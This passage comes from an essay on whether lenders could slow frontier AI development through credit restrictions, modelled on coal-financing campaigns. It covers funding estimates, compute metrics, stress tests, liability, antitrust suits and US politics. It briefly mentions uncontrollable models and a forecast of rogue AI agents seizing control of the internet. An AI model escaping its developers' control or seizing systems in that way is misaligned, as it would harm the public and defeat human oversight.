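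The policy would therefore affect builders most. The big technology groups have sold more than $300 billion of bonds in nine currencies this year, Business Standard reports, so losing a few banks would hardly matter to them. Builders would mainly have to replace bank loans with private credit and guarantees from chipmakers. Nvidia backs so many other companies' debts that investors have nicknamed it the "Bank of Nvidia". However, the Bank of England has noticed some private credit funds becoming choosier about data-centre deals, and it warns that trouble at one company can affect the financing of similar projects. If funds keep becoming choosier, builders who lose their banks may find fewer replacements than they would have a year ago.

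A rough calculation shows how much replacement matters. BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* cited industry forecasts in December 2025 that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside sources. Suppose lenders who would have supplied 30% of the outside money refuse, and others replace half of what they withhold:

$5 trillion × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = $375 billion

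Spending would fall by 7.5% if the companies didn't use more of their own cash. That might delay some sites by several months, which is worthwhile if the aim is delay, but it is far from the closures that campaigners wanted for coal.

Banks have shown little willingness to make even a partial refusal. Anthropic's 22 underwriters shared more than half a billion dollars in fees, and the three that SOC Investment Group had asked to postpone the listing went ahead within a month. Khaleej Times reported that bankers complained privately about how tightly Anthropic and SpaceX controlled their listings, but accepted it. Both companies also negotiated to pay no fees on the extra shares that underwriters may sell when demand is high, which took bargaining power that a coal mining company seeking a loan in 2023 did not have.

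### What an alliance would count

An alliance of lenders would need a common measure of progress, and AI risk has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon. A tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, so a bank can add up tonnes from a steelmaker and an airline. The closest measure in AI is computing power. A bank that supplied 10% of an AI company's funding could count 10% of the calculations the company's chips performed as its own and promise to reduce that number.

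Such a target would be easy to define, but it would measure danger poorly. A laboratory might use the same amount of computing to train a model that can attack computer networks, run a homework helper or test whether a model obeys its instructions. If a better method later trained the same dangerous model with half the computing, the bank would report a 50% improvement with no reduction in danger. The harm also doesn't add up evenly across models, since one that its developer can't control may matter more than a thousand harmless ones.

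In principle, the alliance could count expected harm, meaning the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by the damage. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, its expected harm would be $100 million. But nobody can say whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 100,000, and that thousandfold range is too wide for any bank to use in setting a target for 2030.

The members could instead count safeguards, for example by reporting what share of their AI lending goes to developers that admit outside evaluators, or that assess risks before training as well as before release. Outsiders could check much of this, and it would fit the rules that Amodei has proposed. But a developer can have all these procedures and still build something dangerous. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's members raised their environmental ratings while lending much as before, and AI developers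 might likewise learn to satisfy a checklist without becoming safer.

### Losses to lenders and harm to the public

Supervisors could already run an AI stress test, because banks know how to estimate their losses from falling share prices and defaults. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Katharine Braddick, a deputy governor of the Bank, described the risk of a change in mood towards AI as "a very live part of our supervision". A limitation of such a test is that AI may be least dangerous to the public in the scenario that hurts lenders most.

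Imagine a bank that has lent $100 million to a data-centre builder and would lose 40% if the builder defaulted. The builder's tenant is an AI laboratory:

| Scenario | Chance of default in a year | Bank's expected loss | Likely effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | $0.8 million | Unchanged |
| AI disappoints customers and revenue collapses | 10% | $4 million | Investors and workers lose money, but development slows |
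| AI improves faster than safeguards | 1% | $0.4 million | More risk of accidents, misuse and sudden job losses |

A bank that acted on this test would lend less to weak builders and more to the laboratory that was advancing fastest. Climate stress tests, by contrast, mostly discourage lending to the heaviest emitters, because a carbon price costs them the most. Banks count the damage as their own risk only once a government has imposed that price or is likely to.

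An AI supervisor could copy that feature by testing what would happen if the government halted a model after an accident. Suppose a laboratory borrowed $10 billion at 10% for a site that then stood idle for 90 days. It would owe about $247 million in interest for that period while earning nothing from the site. Lenders who expected such orders would want to know which laboratories were most likely to receive one. The scenario is worth testing only if a halt is plausible, and US law would first have to give someone the power to order it.

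Liability would also bring the two kinds of loss closer together. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the new safety rules. A lender to a careless laboratory might then lose money after an accident, because the victims' claims would leave less to repay the loan. But a lender can't lose more than it lent. If an AI system caused $5 trillion of damage, the bank in the example would still lose at most $100 million, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a serious accident from a catastrophe.

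The two risks overlap where AI threatens the financial system itself. The Bank of England's November report lists AI-assisted cyberattacks and failures to control AI agents among the dangers to financial stability. But its remedies don't rely on restricting credit. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation, including with China, in testing models before and after release.

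A capital surcharge on AI loans would probably have a modest effect as well. Raising the risk weight from 100% to 150%, as in the fossil fuel example, would add about 28 basis points to a loan's interest rate. If a builder borrowed the whole price of its chips, its yearly charge would rise by 0.7%.

### Where the comparison with coal breaks down

A power company that lost its coal loans could borrow for wind or gas instead and supply its customers with the same electricity. A bank that wants slower AI has no obvious substitute to finance. It could fund safety research or simpler systems built for a single task, but a company that wants the best coding assistant won't accept a worse one because it is safer. Cheap capital for alternatives may explain much of climate finance's effect on polluting firms, and banks trying to slow AI largely lack that option.

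AI also moves much faster. It took seven years for 82 banks to adopt coal policies. Amodei, in remarks quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In September he said it might be only six months before swarms of rogue AI agents seized control of the internet. If he is even roughly right about the pace, a lending boycott that grew as slowly as the one against coal would come too late.

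Coal campaigners rarely had to answer the objection that a foreign rival would gain a decisive advantage, but this is the main objection in the case of AI. InfoCom reports that Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, does not want to let China catch up, and he asks Congress to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A Western boycott alone would slow Western laboratories but leave Chinese ones with their existing funding.

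High expected returns make AI harder to restrain too, because they attract new investors to replace those who leave. Scarce money could even make AI development more dangerous. Hartzmark and Shue's argument about polluters may also apply to safety work at a laboratory, which costs money now and may never bring in revenue. A laboratory running out of cash would be tempted to release its next model early.

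Anthropic's recent behaviour fits that worry, though it proves little. Less than two weeks after its record listing, it said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. A company with large reserves can do this more easily than one that must impress investors soon.

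Other differences favour restraint. Hundreds of companies produce coal, but only a handful of laboratories develop the most advanced models, and the builders that supply them constantly need money. A condition on each company's next large loan or share sale would cover most of the US industry within a year or two. Lenders would also sacrifice less than they do by giving up coal customers for good, because they could release the money once a developer had passed its tests.

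The biggest difference from coal is that some AI companies say they want to slow down, as long as their rivals do too. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If every major lender set the same safety conditions, each laboratory could accept them without falling behind the others. In theory, this gives financiers a role they never had with coal companies, which opposed them from the start. But the lenders would have to act together, which competition law makes risky.

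### Antitrust and Washington

AI developers already face the antitrust problem that helped break up the climate alliances. In September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. The plaintiffs say the companies reached the agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and his rivals endorsed it. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They claim that paying subscribers would get less for their money.

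The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because public approval of an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement. They say they want AI safety too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they accept that development needs to slow but object to "collective restraint" in place of individual accountability. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. So even in the plaintiffs' view, the companies could obtain through legislation the slowdown that they may not arrange privately.

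Banks that jointly refused to lend until AI laboratories slowed down could face a similar claim. Their legal position would be weaker than that of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members set their own targets, because their declared purpose would be to slow an industry's output. Large index managers own shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, much as they did in competing coal companies, so a hostile attorney general could reuse the theory of the Texas case against them. A single bank with its own policy would be safer under antitrust law, but it might still draw scrutiny from regulators looking for banks that turn away lawful businesses.

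Amodei has asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions between laboratories. As he described it, the waiver wouldn't cover lenders. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies don't need to wait for an exemption to begin their safety work.

The White House is unlikely to help. Trump described the fear of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX" in response to the September calls. His administration has backed a safety accord with leading AI companies, but the accord is voluntary, and he has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. A bank that restricted AI lending would defy a government that treats AI leadership as a national interest, whereas most early coal policies came from European banks whose governments broadly shared their aims.

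Congress may be more open to AI safety legislation from January. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and The Business Times reports that the results made a safety law more likely. Democrats are still well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, and they disagree about how far to go. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI, while Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

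### Finance alongside a law

A safety law would remove several obstacles for private lenders. It would define which models count as dangerous, so a bank wouldn't have to invent a threshold. Its licensed testers would judge the safeguards, so the bank would only have to check for a valid certificate, which banks are used to doing. Lenders who each followed the same law would also have much less need to agree among themselves.

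Lenders could help enforce rules on AI developers. A loan contract might release money for a new data centre in stages, with each payment depending on the developer's latest risk assessment. A developer that skipped an assessment would lose its funding at once instead of facing a fine years later. Congress could go further and forbid banks and funds from financing any developer that had broken the rules. This would affect data-centre builders most and give them a reason to turn away tenants without a certificate.

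Investors could also make it easier to pass a law. Shareholder proposals can get companies to disclose figures on AI spending and revenue that legislators need as much as investors do. A large pension fund that supported mandatory testing would weaken the claim that all of business opposes it. These contributions are modest, but they don't require anyone to hold 80% of the market or persuade dozens of banks to give up fees.

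Without a law, lenders have the least influence over the companies with the most money. Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary safety commitments. Voluntary restraint by lenders is just as fragile, since a laboratory needs only one financier with enough money. A US law could bind developers in the United States wherever their money came from, but it couldn't bind developers in China, which is why Amodei pairs his proposals for slowing American laboratories with tighter limits on the chips that Chinese ones can buy.
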